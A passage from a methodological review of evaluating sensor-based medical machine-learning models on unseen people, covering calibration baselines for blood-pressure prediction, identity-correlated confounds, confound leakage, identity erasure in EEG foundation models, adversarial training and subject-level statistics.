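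Dias and colleagues used this stricter baseline. Their network predicts blood pressure from an optical pulse recording, using an earlier pulse recording and cuff-style pressure values for calibration. On data from surgical patients, it was more accurate than a program that repeated the calibration values, so the pulse contained some information about changes in pressure. They also gave the network the pressure wave from a sensor inside an artery, rescaled to remove the pressure values. The network met the medical standard with this signal, but they concluded that the optical pulse may not contain enough information for accurate prediction.

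In *Context-Augmented, Session-Calibrated Blood Pressure Tracking from Photoplethysmography*, Adewumi and Oladunni (2026) measured how much the pulse signal adds to other information when predicting blood pressure. They used 7,879 readings from 653 people in AuroraBP, a dataset in which volunteers followed a programme of rest, changes of posture and exercise. Each person's first three cuff readings served as calibration, and the models predicted later readings from the same visit or a return visit 21 to 33 hours later. Nobody in the test set was in the training set.

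| Information used | Systolic error with elapsed time (mmHg) | Without elapsed time (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration average, repeated | – | 9.79 |
| Model with calibration only | 8.43 | 10.02 |
| Calibration and pulse | 8.11 | 8.97 |
| Calibration, posture and activity | 7.92 | 8.08 |
| Calibration, posture, activity and pulse | 7.71 | 7.77 |

The full model's error was about 2.1 mmHg lower than the repeated calibration's, but most of that gain did not need a pulse sensor. Elapsed time alone accounted for 1.4 mmHg, probably because the volunteers exercised and rested on a schedule. In daily life, time since calibration would predict a person's activity much less well. Adding the pulse to a model that already had time, posture and activity reduced the error by only 0.21 mmHg (95% interval 0.11 to 0.32).

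Without elapsed time, the pulse reduced the error by 1.05 mmHg on its own but by 0.31 mmHg once the model had posture and activity. Much of the pulse's information about pressure therefore overlapped with posture and activity. Those labels came from the study's records, but a real device would have to infer them from its sensors.

The number and age of the cuff readings also affect the error. Repeating a single calibration reading gave an error of 10.55 mmHg, and averaging three lowered it to 9.79. In an earlier analysis of 168 people, measuring change from the most recent cuff reading instead of the initial ones cut the model's error from 7.97 to 6.22 mmHg. That step accounted for 84% of the total improvement from the researchers' changes. A study that recalibrates often can therefore report a much lower error without a better sensor or model.

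Repeating the calibration can also be a poor baseline. Adewumi and Oladunni tested another model on 227 surgical patients, calibrated on three early readings. The model's systolic error was 15.4 mmHg, compared with 25.3 for repeating the calibration. But a model that used calibration, time, age, sex and history of high blood pressure, without the pulse signal, had an error of 15.8. If pressures in this group varied as much as they do among the surgical patients in PulseDB, always guessing the average would give an error of about 15.

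The errors also suggest that the predictions stay close to the middle of the range. The error was 9.4 mmHg for systolic pressures between 110 and 140 but 34.1 mmHg at 140 and above, where accuracy matters most for detecting high blood pressure.

### A marker that could give away small changes

Calibration can create a shortcut that a subject-wise split would not prevent. AuroraBP marks some later readings as calibration rows. If a calibration reading were compared with itself, the change would be zero, and a model with access to the marker could learn to predict no change for every marked row. This rule would work equally well for people who were not in the training data.

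Adewumi and Oladunni checked for this leak in four ways:

1. Compare the size of the changes in marked and unmarked rows.
2. Keep the trained models, but leave marked rows out of the score.
3. Retrain without the marker, but still score the marked rows.
4. Remove the marker and exclude marked rows from both training and scoring.

They consider only the fourth check decisive, because the leak could still affect the result of each of the others. In their data, the suspected leak was weak at most. The average systolic change was 6.8 mmHg in marked rows and 9.9 in the others, so the marker could help a model predict a smaller change, but not a value near zero. Posture and activity still improved predictions under the fourth check, by 0.60 mmHg (95% interval 0.34 to 0.87). The main analysis left out all 1,337 marked rows.

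### Baselines and correlation within each person

For a claim about new people without calibration, researchers should compare the model's error with the error from always predicting the training mean. For a calibrated model, they should also compare it with the error from repeating the calibration value, using the same calibration readings and the same time since calibration. The surgical results show why a calibrated model needs both comparisons. To show that the sensor helps, researchers also need the error of the same model without the sensor. In AuroraBP, the full model's error was 21% lower than the error from repeating the calibration value, but only 3% lower than that of the model without the pulse.

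The mean signed error is common in blood-pressure studies but is a poor substitute for these comparisons, because positive and negative errors cancel. A model that always predicts the right average has a mean error of zero. The main model in the AuroraBP study had a mean systolic error of only 0.04 mmHg, but its individual errors had a standard deviation of 11 mmHg, and about 13% of them exceeded 15 mmHg.

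To find out whether a model follows changes, researchers can subtract each person's average reading from their readings and each person's average prediction from their predictions, then correlate what remains:

r_within = corr(ŷ_ij − mean of ŷ_i, y_ij − mean of y_i)

Subtracting each person's average leaves no variation in the predictions of the model that only outputs those averages, so its pooled correlation of 0.88 disappears. The model that predicts every change correctly but gets each person's level wrong has a pooled correlation of only 0.47, while its within-person correlation is 1. People whose pressure barely changed contribute little to this measure, so a study needs readings taken at rest, during activity and on different days.

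A high within-person correlation can mislead. A model that predicts a rise of 1 mmHg for every 10 mmHg rise in blood pressure has a perfect correlation, so researchers should also report the within-person error in mmHg. If they split overlapping windows randomly between training and test sets, a model can score well by copying the pressure from a neighbouring training window. If everyone exercises at the same point in the session, elapsed time alone can produce a correlation within each person. Researchers can detect this by computing the same correlation for the model without its sensor input.

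## When accuracy on unseen people still has the wrong cause

A subject-wise split stops a model from recalling the label of someone it trained on. But the model can still use an identity-correlated trait, which is a property, such as age, that shows in the signal, stays the same across a person's records, and correlates with the label in the people studied. The trait can help the model predict labels for unseen people because new patients tend to share it with the patients in the training data.

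In Little's example, where all the patients are older than the healthy people, a model could diagnose new people by estimating their age. Little adds that everyone might then accept the result simply because the researchers had split the data by subject.

An age difference between groups can inflate a model's accuracy even when their ages overlap. Suppose patients are 70 years old on average and controls 60, with ages in each group normally distributed and a standard deviation of 10 years. A model that estimated age perfectly and detected nothing else would have an AUC of 0.76. It would do just as well on new people recruited in the same way. In a clinic where patients and healthy visitors had the same age distribution, its AUC would be 0.5.

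Body size and medication can cause the same problem. Weight and height affect the forces under the feet. If most patients take a drug that alters the heart rhythm or the EEG, a model may detect the drug, which doesn't help diagnose someone who has not started treatment. A model can also tell the groups apart by recording site or equipment, as may have happened in Zare's comparison of Western and Korean EEG datasets.

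Small groups of patients and controls can also differ by chance, as in Saeb and colleagues' simulation. If the difference is large, it appears in both the training and test people, so a model that uses it scores higher on a subject-wise test. Recruiting more people reduces these chance differences, but not differences caused by how the researchers recruit.

### COVID-19 from voices and coughs

Recruitment can make even a very large study's results misleading. For *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening* (2022), Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues collected recordings from 67,842 people in the UK, 23,514 of whom had tested positive for COVID-19. Their main network detected infection with an AUC of 0.846 on a random test set, but the AUC fell to 0.619 on a test set with equal numbers of infected and uninfected people for each combination of age, gender and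 symptoms.

Most participants had taken a COVID-19 test because they had symptoms. Among people recruited this way, the correlation between having symptoms and being infected was 0.66, compared with 0.15 in a random sample of a population in which 2% are infected. A network could therefore score well by detecting whether someone sounded ill. Symptoms are less stable than a trait like age, but they inflate accuracy on unseen people in the same way.

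Symptoms are also partly an effect of COVID-19, so matching on them removes some real signs of the disease. The matched score therefore measures only whether the audio contains information that people could not report themselves. Coppock and colleagues also tested this on a group chosen to resemble the general population. A model using only reported symptoms and demographic data had an AUC of 0.757, and the audio network had an AUC of 0.733. A model using both had an AUC of 0.787, so adding the audio gave a small improvement.

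The remaining 0.619 may not come from COVID-19 either, since the groups could differ in unreported symptoms or in where people recorded themselves. To explore this, the researchers took a cruder classifier that they expected to rely on such differences and removed the test cases it had labelled correctly. The network's balanced accuracy on the rest was 51%. This is weak evidence, because removing the cases that one classifier gets right will usually lower another's score even if both detect the disease.

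### Testing on people who share the trait

Researchers can match patients and controls in the training data, the test data or both. Matching the training data means discarding people, which usually makes the model worse. Varoquaux also warns that a model trained only on people who moved by similar amounts in a brain scanner would work only on scans with that amount of movement. In the COVID-19 study, matching the training data as well as the test data raised the AUC only from 0.619 to 0.635.

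Matching only the test data is often enough to find out whether a trait explains the score. Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues (2022), in *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models*, propose choosing test people among whom the label y and the trait z are independent:

p(y, z) = p(y) × p(z)

Their algorithm starts with everyone in the test set and repeatedly moves four people to the training set. It is more likely to move people whose combination of label and trait is overrepresented, such as old patients. If label and trait are too closely related, few test sets are suitable, and the algorithm keeps selecting the same people for testing. In Little's example, where every patient is older than every control, no test set exists in which age and diagnosis are unrelated.

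Another option is to divide the people in the test set into strata, groups with the same value of the trait, and compute the score within each. In the example with average ages of 70 and 60, the age-estimating model would have an AUC of 0.5 among people of the same age. *Conversational speech for respiratory triage in primary care* reports this kind of check on 11 voice classifiers, trained and tested on recordings from 379,225 patients. Six passed checks on all six demographic, geographic and time-related characteristics. Most of the other five still distinguished patients when the characteristic was held fixed, though the influenza classifier did so only weakly because the season accounted for most of its score. Strata require large samples, because dividing 22 people into five age groups, for example, leaves four or five in each.

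Researchers can also compare predictions within one outcome class. If older healthy people get higher disease scores than younger healthy people, the model is responding to something other than the disease, because none of them has it. The same pattern among patients is harder to interpret, since older patients may have more advanced disease. *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* (Spisak, 2022) proposes the partial confounder test, which uses permutations to check whether predictions are related to a trait after accounting for the true label. *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?* also uses a full confounder test, which checks whether the trait could fully explain the model's predictions.

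A model can depend partly on age and still detect the disease. If Parkinson's disease and ageing both slow people down, a model that uses walking speed will give older healthy people higher scores, even though slowness is a real sign of the disease. A simple baseline, suggested by Chyzhyk and colleagues, is to predict the label from the trait alone, in this case age. If age alone gives an AUC of 0.76 and the sensor gives 0.78, the sensor may add very little.

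All of these checks require researchers to have recorded the trait. They cannot match people on a medication that nobody wrote down.

### Regressing out a trait can leak it

Many researchers instead try to remove the trait from the signal. They fit a regression that predicts each feature x from the trait z, and subtract the prediction:

x_clean = x − ŵz

*Confound-leakage* shows that the subtraction can introduce information about the trait even when researchers estimate ŵ from only the training people, as Chyzhyk and colleagues recommend.

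A feature that is either 0 or 1, and averages 0.50 in older people and 0.52 in younger people, reveals almost nothing about age. With two age groups, regressing out age means subtracting each group's average, which leaves older people with values of −0.50 or 0.50 and younger people with −0.52 or 0.48. A decision tree can now identify everyone's age group from the second decimal place, and if most of the older people are patients, it can use the age group to predict the diagnosis. A linear model cannot easily use such small differences.

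*Confound-leakage* describes a realistic case in which a random forest used speech features to distinguish people with ADHD from controls. Regressing out age, sex, education and a depression score raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. Regressing out the depression score alone raised it to 0.91. The researchers then shuffled the speech features before the correction, so that they contained no information about anyone, and the AUC was still 0.84. The correction had put the depression score into the features, and that score correlated with the diagnosis at 0.61. The researchers traced the leak to features that did not follow a bell curve. It did not come from decimal places, because these features were not rounded.

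A score that rises after correction is therefore suspicious, although removing a trait can also uncover a real signal. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reports that models predicted cognitive test results from speech better after researchers regressed out sex, age and education. The researchers concluded that the correction had leaked information, but the improvements were small. Shuffling the features before correction, as in the ADHD study, is a more direct check, but it can miss a leak that depends on how the features and the trait vary together.

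### Three explanations for a good score

Lin and colleagues looked for identity-correlated traits in another way, by examining the features inside a model. They studied three EEG foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on unlabelled recordings and meant to be useful for many tasks. LaBraM was pretrained on about 2,500 hours of EEG, CBraMod on about 9,000 and REVE on about 60,000. Each converts five seconds of EEG into a list of 200 or 512 numbers, and a simple classifier can then learn to predict a label from these numbers. Lin and colleagues give three possible explanations for a high score on new people:

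1. The model has learned a sign of the condition that is common to different people.
2. It has learned stable traits that go with the label in this dataset.
3. It has learned a mixture of both that the classifier cannot separate.

They chose four datasets to cover two distinctions: whether the label varies within a person, and whether earlier research had established an EEG marker for it that holds across people. For mental arithmetic, the established markers are changes in the theta and alpha rhythms. For Alzheimer's disease, the marker is a slower and weaker alpha rhythm at the back of the head. The last column gives the range for the three foundation models, with and without further training (fine-tuning) on the dataset:

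| Label | Varies within a person | Established marker | People | Balanced accuracy on new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest or mental arithmetic | yes | yes | 36 | 0.69–0.76 |
| Rested or deprived of sleep | yes | no | 36 | 0.48–0.56 |
| Alzheimer's disease or healthy | no | yes | 65 | 0.75–0.81 |
| High or low stress | rarely | no | 17 | 0.43–0.50 |

An earlier evaluation had reported a balanced accuracy of 0.90 on the stress recordings, with the same people in the training and test sets. Fourteen of the 17 people had the same stress label in all their recordings, so a model that recognised the person could usually give the right label. But 0.90 was the best result from four random splits, and the worst was 0.67, so part of the fall to 0.43–0.50 on new people comes from comparing the best split with an average. The other methods that Lin and colleagues tried on new people reached at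 most 0.545, so there is little sign that anything in these recordings predicts stress in people the model has not seen.

The three explanations matter most for Alzheimer's disease, where the score on new people is good and the label never changes within a person.

### How much the features vary between people

To measure how strongly the features reflect identity, Lin and colleagues divided their total variation into parts:

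SS_total ≈ SS_label + SS_subject + SS_residual

SS stands for sum of squares. SS_subject is calculated by averaging the features of each person's windows, taking the squared distance from that average to the overall average, multiplying it by the person's number of windows, and adding up the results for everyone. SS_label is calculated the same way, with one average per label.

Even random numbers give a subject share above zero, because averages of random numbers differ slightly. With S people and N windows, the expected share is (S − 1)/(N − 1). The researchers compared the real share with this baseline:

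| Dataset | Label share | Subject share | Random baseline | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental arithmetic | 1–2% | 27–30% | 2.05% | 13–15 |
| Sleep deprivation | 0.5–2% | 31–39% | 0.83% | 37–47 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 5–7% | 46–59% | 0.66% | 70–89 |
| Stress | 1–3% | 18–21% | 0.29% | 63–71 |

The subject share, which is the fraction of variation that differences between people account for, was 13 to 89 times the random baseline. This ratio depends heavily on how many windows each dataset contains. The stress data have a lower subject share than the arithmetic data but a much higher ratio, because they have more windows and fewer people. The shares are more informative than the ratios. The subject share ranges from a fifth to over half, while the label accounts for at most 7% of the variation. For Alzheimer's disease, the label share is part of the subject share because each person has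 only one diagnosis.

Fine-tuning increased the subject share for every model and dataset, by 10 to 63 percentage points. The label share rose by 0.6 to 8.4 points in the two datasets with established markers. In the other two, it often fell and never rose by more than 0.8 points. Lin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning strengthens identity information in every case but strengthens label information only if there is a marker to learn. The increase in the subject share may be partly artificial. In a related analysis, they took each person's fine-tuned features from the model that had not trained on that person, which meant combining features from five separately trained models. If they did the same here, differences between the models would count as differences between people.

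### Erasing the directions that separate people

Lin and colleagues then removed identity from the features using LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) and tested whether the label became easier or harder to predict. LEACE removes the directions in which people's average features differ, while changing the features as little as possible.

Suppose each window has two features. One person has (1, 0) at rest and (1, 1) during arithmetic, and another has (5, 0) and (5, 1). Their averages are (1, 0.5) and (5, 0.5), which differ only in the first feature. Erasure removes that feature and keeps the second, which separates arithmetic from rest in both people. With k people, erasure removes up to k − 1 directions.

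Before erasure, a linear classifier identified people with a balanced accuracy of 59% to 99.5%, but afterwards it did no better than chance. On the arithmetic data, balanced accuracy for telling arithmetic from rest in new people rose by 12.0 percentage points for LaBraM, 7.4 for REVE and 6.0 for CBraMod. LaBraM reached 87.5%, slightly above the 84.7% of a simple classifier that used the strength of standard brain rhythms. On the sleep data, where accuracy was already close to chance, the changes were inconsistent.

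Erasure also raised accuracy by 4 to 27 points in three other datasets with established markers. In two datasets without them, it lowered accuracy in five of six cases. Lin and colleagues report gains in all 12 cases with an established marker (p = 0.00024), but those cases come from three models tested on the same four datasets. If only the datasets count as independent, the probability that all four would improve by chance is 1 in 16.

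These gains do not show that the models had been using an identity shortcut. Everyone in the arithmetic data contributed recordings of both arithmetic and rest, so identity alone could not predict the label. Large differences between people had more likely made a small shared change harder to learn.

Lin and colleagues also do not say whether they used the test people's recordings to find the directions to erase. If they did, the gains apply to a device that first collects unlabelled recordings from each new user, perhaps in both conditions, and may not apply to people it has never recorded.

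### Why erasure fails for a diagnosis

For trait labels, erasing identity also erases the label, even if the model has found a perfect sign of the disease. The average for patients is a weighted average of the individual patients' averages, and the same is true for controls. Erasure gives every person the same average, so the two groups also have the same average, and a linear classifier has no difference in averages to use.

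Accuracy would fall to chance after erasure under all three explanations, so Lin and colleagues leave the effect on diagnostic accuracy undefined for Alzheimer's disease and stress. The method therefore works only where identity cannot predict the label, which excludes the cases where an identity-correlated trait is most likely to be the cause. More recordings per person would not help unless the label changed between them. For a condition that comes and goes, researchers can record the same people with and without it. For dementia, Lin and colleagues recommend checking whether the features the model relies on match a sign of the disease established by other research.

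### The spectral background and the direction of change

One possible carrier of identity is the smooth background of the EEG spectrum. EEG power falls as frequency rises, and rhythms such as alpha appear as peaks above this falling curve. The height and slope of the curve differ between people and stay fairly stable over time. Lin and colleagues modelled power at frequency f as:

log₁₀ power(f) = b − χ log₁₀ f + peaks

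The background has height b and slope χ. It was removed from the recordings, which were then passed through the models again, and new classifiers were trained to identify people. Accuracy fell by 9 to 19 percentage points for LaBraM and CBraMod, but by at most 1.2 for REVE. For LaBraM on the arithmetic data, it fell from about 88% to 69%, so most of the identity information came from something other than the background.

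Removing the background changed accuracy for Alzheimer's disease by between −2.8 and +3.1 points. This is some evidence that the models' good scores did not depend on the background, though they could still depend on age, medication or another trait.

The procedure for removing peaks changed no result by more than 0.8 points. This is surprising because the established markers for both arithmetic and Alzheimer's disease are rhythms, which should appear as peaks. Either the models used something other than these markers, or the procedure left most of the peaks in place. If most peaks remained, the procedure is also a weak control for the effects of processing the signal.

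For labels that vary within a person, the researchers also tested whether people's features change in the same direction. They subtracted each person's average features in one state from their average in the other, then compared these differences between people using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The average similarity was between 0.07 and 0.15 for arithmetic and about 0 for sleep deprivation.

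A cosine of 0.15 is small, but features with hundreds of dimensions can vary between people in many ways, and a weak common direction can be enough for a classifier. Without any common direction, a model calibrated to one person could work well for that person and fail for everyone else. The sleep result may have a simpler explanation. Each person was recorded once in each state, in separate sessions, so their "change" includes any difference in how the electrode cap sat on their head.

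The study has only one small dataset for each combination of label and marker, so it cannot establish general rules about which labels foundation models can learn. The stress result could be due to the 17 people, the questionnaire or the recordings as easily as to the lack of a marker. REVE's design also differs from that of the other two models in at least five ways, so the results do not show why its identity information survives when the background is removed. The study most firmly supports a limited conclusion, that features can identify people very well whether or not they predict the label.

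### Training a model to ignore identity

Other researchers try to prevent networks from learning identity in the first place. In adversarial training, one part of the network computes features, a second predicts the label and a third, the adversary, tries to identify the person. The adversary learns to recognise people, while the first part learns to make it fail. The first part minimises:

loss = label error − λ × identity error

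The setting λ controls how strongly the training suppresses identity.

Like erasure, adversarial training is risky for trait labels because signs of the disease also help to identify people, so it pushes the network to discard them. With state labels, predicting the label and removing identity conflict less, unless people perform different mixes of activities.

Calatrava-Nicolás, Miyauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Inter-Subject Variability in Adversarial Learning for Inertial Sensor-Based Human Activity Recognition*, compared three adversaries using LOSO on three datasets of body-worn motion sensors. One adversary names the person, and another decides whether two windows come from the same person. Their new one also makes this decision, but only for two windows of the same activity. These are the average F1 scores:

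| Training | PAMAP2 (8 people) | REALDISP (17 people) | MHEALTH (10 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.823 | 0.910 | 0.888 |
| Name the person | 0.787 | 0.939 | 0.889 |
| Same person or not | 0.764 | 0.945 | 0.901 |
| Same person or not, within one activity | 0.864 | 0.965 | 0.907 |

On PAMAP2, the network performed worse with either ordinary adversary than with none. The new adversary gave the best result on all three datasets. A likely reason is that it cannot use a person's mix of activities to identify them, so training is less likely to make the network discard information about the activity.

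The gains over using no adversary are uncertain, because the standard deviations were between 0.04 and 0.16, with only 8 to 17 people per dataset. The adversarial networks also had an extra training stage of 150 passes through the data, which could explain some of their advantage. The comparison between the adversaries is fairer, since Calatrava-Nicolás and colleagues kept the rest of the network the same.

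Contrastive learning is a gentler method. The network learns to place two altered copies of the same window close together and all other windows further away. Because one person's windows resemble each other, a network can do much of this by grouping windows by person. *Subject Invariant Contrastive Learning for Human Activity Recognition* (Yarici, Kokilepersaud and colleagues, 2025) changes the weight on pairs of different windows from the same person to push them further apart, so the network has to separate a person's walking from their sitting.

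Accuracy on unseen people rose from 71.7% to 73.6% on one motion-sensor dataset, and by about one or two percentage points in most other tests. The tests split the data by subject, though apparently not by leave-one-subject-out (LOSO). The same method could do harm in diagnosis, because it would push apart windows from the same patient, which all share a label.

Results on trait labels are mixed. In *BioFormer*, Du, Li and colleagues (2026) added an adversary to several networks and tested them on new people, using two EEG datasets and one ECG dataset in which each person had a single diagnosis. Accuracy or F1 improved in 7 of 16 comparisons. The changes ranged from a gain of 6.0 points to a loss of 4.1 and averaged about 0.1. None of five other general methods for reducing differences between people improved more than 7 comparisons. Du and colleagues' own method, which adjusts the strength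 and timing of different frequency bands without using anyone's identity, improved 13.

The evidence for blood pressure is no more encouraging. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable Blood Pressure Estimation from Multi-Wavelength PPG Using Curriculum-Adversarial Learning*, used optical pulse recordings from 180 people, with the test people kept separate:

| Training | Systolic error (mmHg) | Diastolic error (mmHg) |
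|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16.1 | 7.2 |
| With adversary | 17.1 | 7.1 |
| High blood pressure first, then exact values | 14.3 | 7.1 |
| Both | 14.2 | 6.4 |

The adversary alone increased the systolic error. Almost all of the systolic improvement came from training the network to detect high blood pressure before estimating exact values. The test group had only about 35 people, so differences of around 1 mmHg may be due to chance. Each person had a single short recording, which makes blood pressure a fixed property of the person in these data, so suppressing identity could suppress blood pressure as well.

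### What remains after identity is suppressed

A network's features can still identify people even when the adversary fails to recognise them. After adversarial training, Du and colleagues trained a new classifier to identify people from the network's features. Its F1 score was 90% on an EEG dataset of 23 people and 99% on an ECG dataset of 198. Similarly, after Lin and colleagues tried to erase identity from REVE's features in the sleep data, a linear classifier identified the correct person in only 1% of windows, but a small neural network did so in 56%.

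A model might rely on a trait correlated with identity even if no classifier could recognise people from the model's features. Suppose a network reduces every recording from 100 people to one feature: whether the person is over 65. If half of them are, the best possible identity classifier will be right 2% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing. Yet the network could be diagnosing people entirely by their age. An identity classifier would also do no better than guessing on a network that gives the same output for everyone, but that network would be useless.

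Conversely, a model can retain information about identity and still work for new people. Du and colleagues' full model had the highest F1 score on new people among 13 models on both of the datasets just described, at 80% for EEG and 85% for ECG. A classifier trained on its features could identify people with F1 scores of 90% and 98%, respectively. This can happen when one direction in the features separates people and another separates the labels, as in the two-feature example of arithmetic and rest.

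Some researchers therefore argue against removing identity at all. *Aligning Shared and Routed Experts for Cross-Subject EEG Generalization* (2026) warns that forcing everyone's EEG into a common form may suppress personal patterns useful for the task. *Taming foundation model with invariance-oriented pre-training for broad-spectrum EEG analysis* (2026) recommends features that keep stable differences between people while leaving disease and activity easy to distinguish. In their survey of EEG methods, Li and colleagues suggest giving the network each training subject's identity code so it can learn which differences are personal.

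Du and colleagues' results only partly support this argument. They show that features which identify people can also predict diagnoses in people the model has not seen. But each person in those two datasets has only one diagnosis, so the model could be predicting it from the disease or from a trait such as age, and we cannot tell which by measuring how strongly its features identify people.

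## How much evidence supports a claim about new people

A subject-wise test on ten people can give the same accuracy as one on a thousand, but it is much weaker evidence. The evidence is also stronger the more closely the people tested, their sensors and their surroundings match those the model is intended for.

### Counting people instead of records

Two records from the same person tell researchers less than two records from different people. Statisticians express the loss as a design effect. If each person contributes m records, and ρ is the correlation between two records from the same person, then:

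design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Dividing the number of records by the design effect gives the number of independent records that would be equally informative. With 40 subjects, 40 records each and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.5 = 20.5, so the 1,600 records are about as informative as 78 independent ones.

| Records from each of 40 people | Total records | Equivalent independent records |
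|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 80 | 53 |
| 10 | 400 | 73 |
| 40 | 1,600 | 78 |
| 1,000 | 40,000 | 80 |

However many records these 40 people supply, the total can't exceed 40/ρ, or 80. Recording 80 people once each would be just as informative.

For an accuracy figure, ρ describes how strongly a person's records tend to be right or wrong together, not how similar their signals are. In the study of sideways hops and fear of injury, 72 people made 623 hops. The spread in accuracy between people implies a ρ of roughly 0.44, so those hops provide about as much evidence as 140 independent ones. If a model gets either all or none of each person's records right, ρ is 1 and the amount of evidence depends only on the number of people.

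### Intervals over people

With a trait label, researchers can combine each person's records into one decision and count the people classified correctly. In the autism study's subject-wise test, that was 30 of 40 children, or 0.75. The Wilson interval shows the uncertainty around such a proportion. For a proportion p among n people, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

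With 30 of 40 children classified correctly, the 95% interval runs from 60% to 86%. If each child had supplied 40 records and the researchers had wrongly treated all 1,600 as independent, they would have reported an interval of 73% to 77%. Narrowing the interval to about five percentage points either side of 75% requires roughly 290 people.

Suppose a developer claims that a model is right for at least 80% of new people and tests the model on 40. If the model is right for 37 or more, the whole confidence interval lies above 0.80, which supports the claim. If it is right for 27 or fewer, the whole interval lies below 0.80, which counts against the claim. Any result from 28 to 36, such as 30, is inconclusive.

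For an AUC or an average error, researchers can resample whole people, a method known as the subject-level bootstrap:

1. Draw as many people as the study has, at random and with replacement, so some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Include all the test predictions for each person drawn, as many times as that person was drawn.
3. Calculate the score.
4. Repeat a few thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

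Researchers compare two models by calculating both scores on the same draw and recording the difference. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* used this pairing to compare record-wise and subject-wise scores for the voice recordings.

Resampling individual records instead of subjects would make the interval too narrow, because it treats the 1,600 records as independent. Resampling subjects is also unreliable with very few people, because it can only reuse those in the study. If a study has eight controls and none of them has a tremor from another cause, no resample will include a control with such a tremor.

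The bootstrap also leaves out the uncertainty that comes from which people the models were trained on, because it reuses predictions from existing models. The Wilson interval has a similar weakness after cross-validation, because the models behind the 40 decisions were trained on mostly the same people.

### Comparing two models

Researchers often compare two models by running ten-fold cross-validation on both and applying a paired t-test to the ten differences in score. The test assumes that the differences are independent, but any two training sets share eight of their nine folds, and each test fold is in the training set for the other nine rounds. The differences therefore tend to be positively correlated, so their spread understates the real uncertainty. Splitting by subject doesn't remove the problem, because the same people still appear in several training sets.

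Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, started with 1,875 studies that compared models, 54% of which did not clearly report any test or confidence interval for the comparison. Zeng and colleagues then examined 210 studies from journals with high impact factors and found that 204 (97%) used a test that assumes independent folds.

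They then simulated comparisons between models that were equally good by design. They made two copies of a dataset, independently scrambled the same share of labels in each, and trained the same algorithm on both. A valid test should find a difference in at most 5% of such comparisons. Across 420 scenarios, the paired t-test found a difference about 19% of the time after a single ten-fold cross-validation and 77% of the time after 30 repeats. Further repeats push the rate towards 100%, because the test counts every repeat as new data.

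Entering every record's result into the test, instead of one average per fold, increased false positives. In one of the four datasets, the false positive rate after a single cross-validation rose from 24% to 38%. If each person is recorded several times, the correlation between their records could raise the rate further.

The corrected resampled t-test allows for the overlap. If d̄ is the average of J differences, s² is their variance, and n_test and n_train are the sizes of the test and training sets, then:

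t = d̄ / √[(1/J + n_test/n_train) × s²]

The ordinary test has only 1/J inside the brackets. Suppose one model's accuracy is on average 3 percentage points higher than another's over ten folds, and the differences have a standard deviation of 4 points. The ordinary t is 2.4, which is just significant (p = 0.04). With n_test/n_train = 1/9, the corrected t is 1.6 (p = 0.14). If the researchers repeated the cross-validation 30 times and got the same average and spread, the ordinary t would rise to 13, even though no new people were added, and the corrected t would rise to 2.2.

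That 2.2 would be barely significant, and the correction isn't perfect. It assumes that the correlation between folds equals the share of data in each test fold. In Zeng and colleagues' main simulations of repeated ten-fold cross-validation, the corrected test's false-positive rate was significantly above 5% in 44% of scenarios, though it stayed under control in a second set of simulations built differently.

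Zeng and colleagues' own method, SHARP (split-half repeated), estimates the correlation from the data. It splits the dataset into two random halves, runs cross-validation separately in each, and repeats this with new splits. The two results from each split are independent because the halves share no data. If people were recorded more than once, all of a person's recordings would have to go in the same half. SHARP kept false positives near 5% in nearly all scenarios and detected real differences at least as well as the other valid tests. However, each model learns from less than half the data, so a study of 40 people would compare models trained on fewer than 20. For small samples, Zeng and colleagues suggest the corrected t-test.

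Accuracy figures can be correct even if the significance test comparing them is invalid, and a large difference may still be significant under a better test. The papers most in doubt are those whose preferred method won by only a few percentage points.

What a difference in scores means also depends on the baseline. Li and colleagues tested wrist-sensor models on recordings from a study of 469 people who were healthy, had Parkinson's disease or had another diagnosis. No person was in both the training and test data, and all of a person's windows were combined into one decision. Their pretrained network had an F1 score of 55.2%, more than 25 points above the same network trained from scratch. But a network with random weights scored 51.7% when they trained only its final layer. The evidence that pretraining helped with diagnosis is therefore a 3.5-point difference, which needs a confidence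 interval calculated across people before anyone relies on it.

### What an average hides

A model with an average accuracy of 80% across 40 people could be right 80% of the time for each person, or always right for 32 of them and always wrong for the other eight. Those eight would be better off without a device that relied on the model, and using it more would not help them. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by plotting each person's accuracy and reporting the median, the range and the results for the tenth of people with the lowest accuracy.

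In a study of 40 people, the tenth for whom the model is least accurate is only four people. If each person has few records, some of the four may also be in that group by chance, so their measured accuracy will be lower than their true accuracy. Researchers can check this by recording the same people again.

A test without any failures leaves room for some in the population. If the model works for all n people tested, the share of the population for whom it fails could still be as high as:

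1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the upper limit at 95% confidence. It is 7% for 40 people and 26% for ten.

Results by group can show whether failures are concentrated among, for example, older people or those with darker skin, but a small study may have too few people in each group to tell. If eight of the 40 people are over 75 and the model is right for six of them, the interval is 0.41 to 0.93. The study then can't show whether the model works for older people, even if the overall result looks good.

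Public blood-pressure datasets contain mostly normal pressures, and Potail and colleagues warn that a model can have a low average error while failing at the high and low pressures that matter for treatment. They ask researchers to report results separately for low, normal, elevated and high pressure.

Potail and colleagues describe mixed evidence on skin tone. Melanin absorbs much of the green light that most wrist sensors use, and several studies found larger heart-rate errors in people with darker skin, but a test of six commercial devices found no significant effect. Blood-pressure models may be more sensitive to skin tone than heart-rate models because they also use the size and shape of the pulse wave. Potail and colleagues therefore consider skin-tone bias a plausible risk that has not yet been demonstrated. Only tests on people with a wide range of skin tones can settle the question.

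### When accuracy rises with the number of training people

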